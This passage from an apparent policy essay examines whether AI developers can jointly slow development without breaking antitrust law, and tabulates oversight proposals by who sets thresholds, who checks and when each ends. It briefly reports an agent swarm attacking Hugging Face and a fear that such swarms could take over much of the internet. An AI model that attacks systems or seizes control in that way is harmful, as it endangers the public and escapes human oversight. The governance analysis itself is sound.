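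### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Thresholds would be easier to set if models improved more slowly. In July, more than a thousand people at AI companies asked for a way to pace development, and in September Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it makes models more capable. Constantin explains that Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, not for development to stop. Amodei's main fear was a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

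A company can slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which generally prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) raised this problem after Anthropic suggested in June that the world should have the option of a coordinated, verified pause.

An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if it is meant to protect safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Companies can also use cooperation to avoid improving safety. In 1969, the US government accused the big car makers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without a trial.

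Amodei proposes asking the government to mediate these discussions or permit them narrowly. The US Defense Production Act already lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and use them as a defence against antitrust claims, as medical suppliers did during the Covid-19 pandemic. But that law exists mainly to increase the supply of important goods, so an agreement to slow production would fit it awkwardly. Congress could write a new exemption that covered safety measures and release dates but not prices.

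The companies would also have to trust each other. For example, a developer that would gain 50 by secretly continuing and lose 100 if caught would keep the agreement only if it thought the chance of getting caught was above one half. Embedded evaluators could raise that chance, which may be why Amodei proposed them together with the agreement. The evaluators couldn't do much about a developer that never signed, especially one abroad.

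A slowdown would also benefit the companies already ahead by protecting them from rivals. This doesn't make Amodei insincere, but it is a good reason for a public body to decide how long the slowdown lasts and what would end it. Without such an end point, a temporary agreement between competitors could become a lasting cartel.

### The proposals compared

The table gives the main answers. "Open" means that the proposal's supporters have not publicly settled the point.

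| Proposal | Who sets the threshold meanwhile? | What happens if nobody acts? | Who checks? | When does it end? | From a company it would regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic provisional threshold | The legislature | The restriction starts | A public agency | On a fixed date, or when the agency sets its own threshold | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The release goes ahead | Evaluators the developer chooses | When the agreement ends | Yes, Anthropic and OpenAI |
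| EU teams in laboratories | The developer, under the Code | The release goes ahead | EU staff | Open | No |
| Frontier AI auditing | The developer, regulators and industry practice | The release goes ahead | Independent auditors, supervised by another body | Each finding lapses when conditions change | No, but some contributors work for evaluators |
| Safety cases before further training | Open | Training stops | Open | Open | Yes, OpenAI |
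| Public taxonomy of choices | The developer | The release goes ahead | The AI Office and the public | No end date | No |
| Public screen with classified tests | The government | The developer may release when time runs out | The government | Congress reconsiders it if officials repeatedly fail to report | No |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | The developer may proceed after 30 days if testers find nothing | Government examiners, later with private auditors | After nine years, unless Congress renews it | No |
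| Federation of American Scientists' changes to the executive order | The National Security Agency | The release goes ahead | Federally funded research centres | No end date | No |
| Coordinated slowdown | Developers, possibly with government mediation | Each developer sets its own pace | Outside evaluators | Open | Yes, Anthropic |
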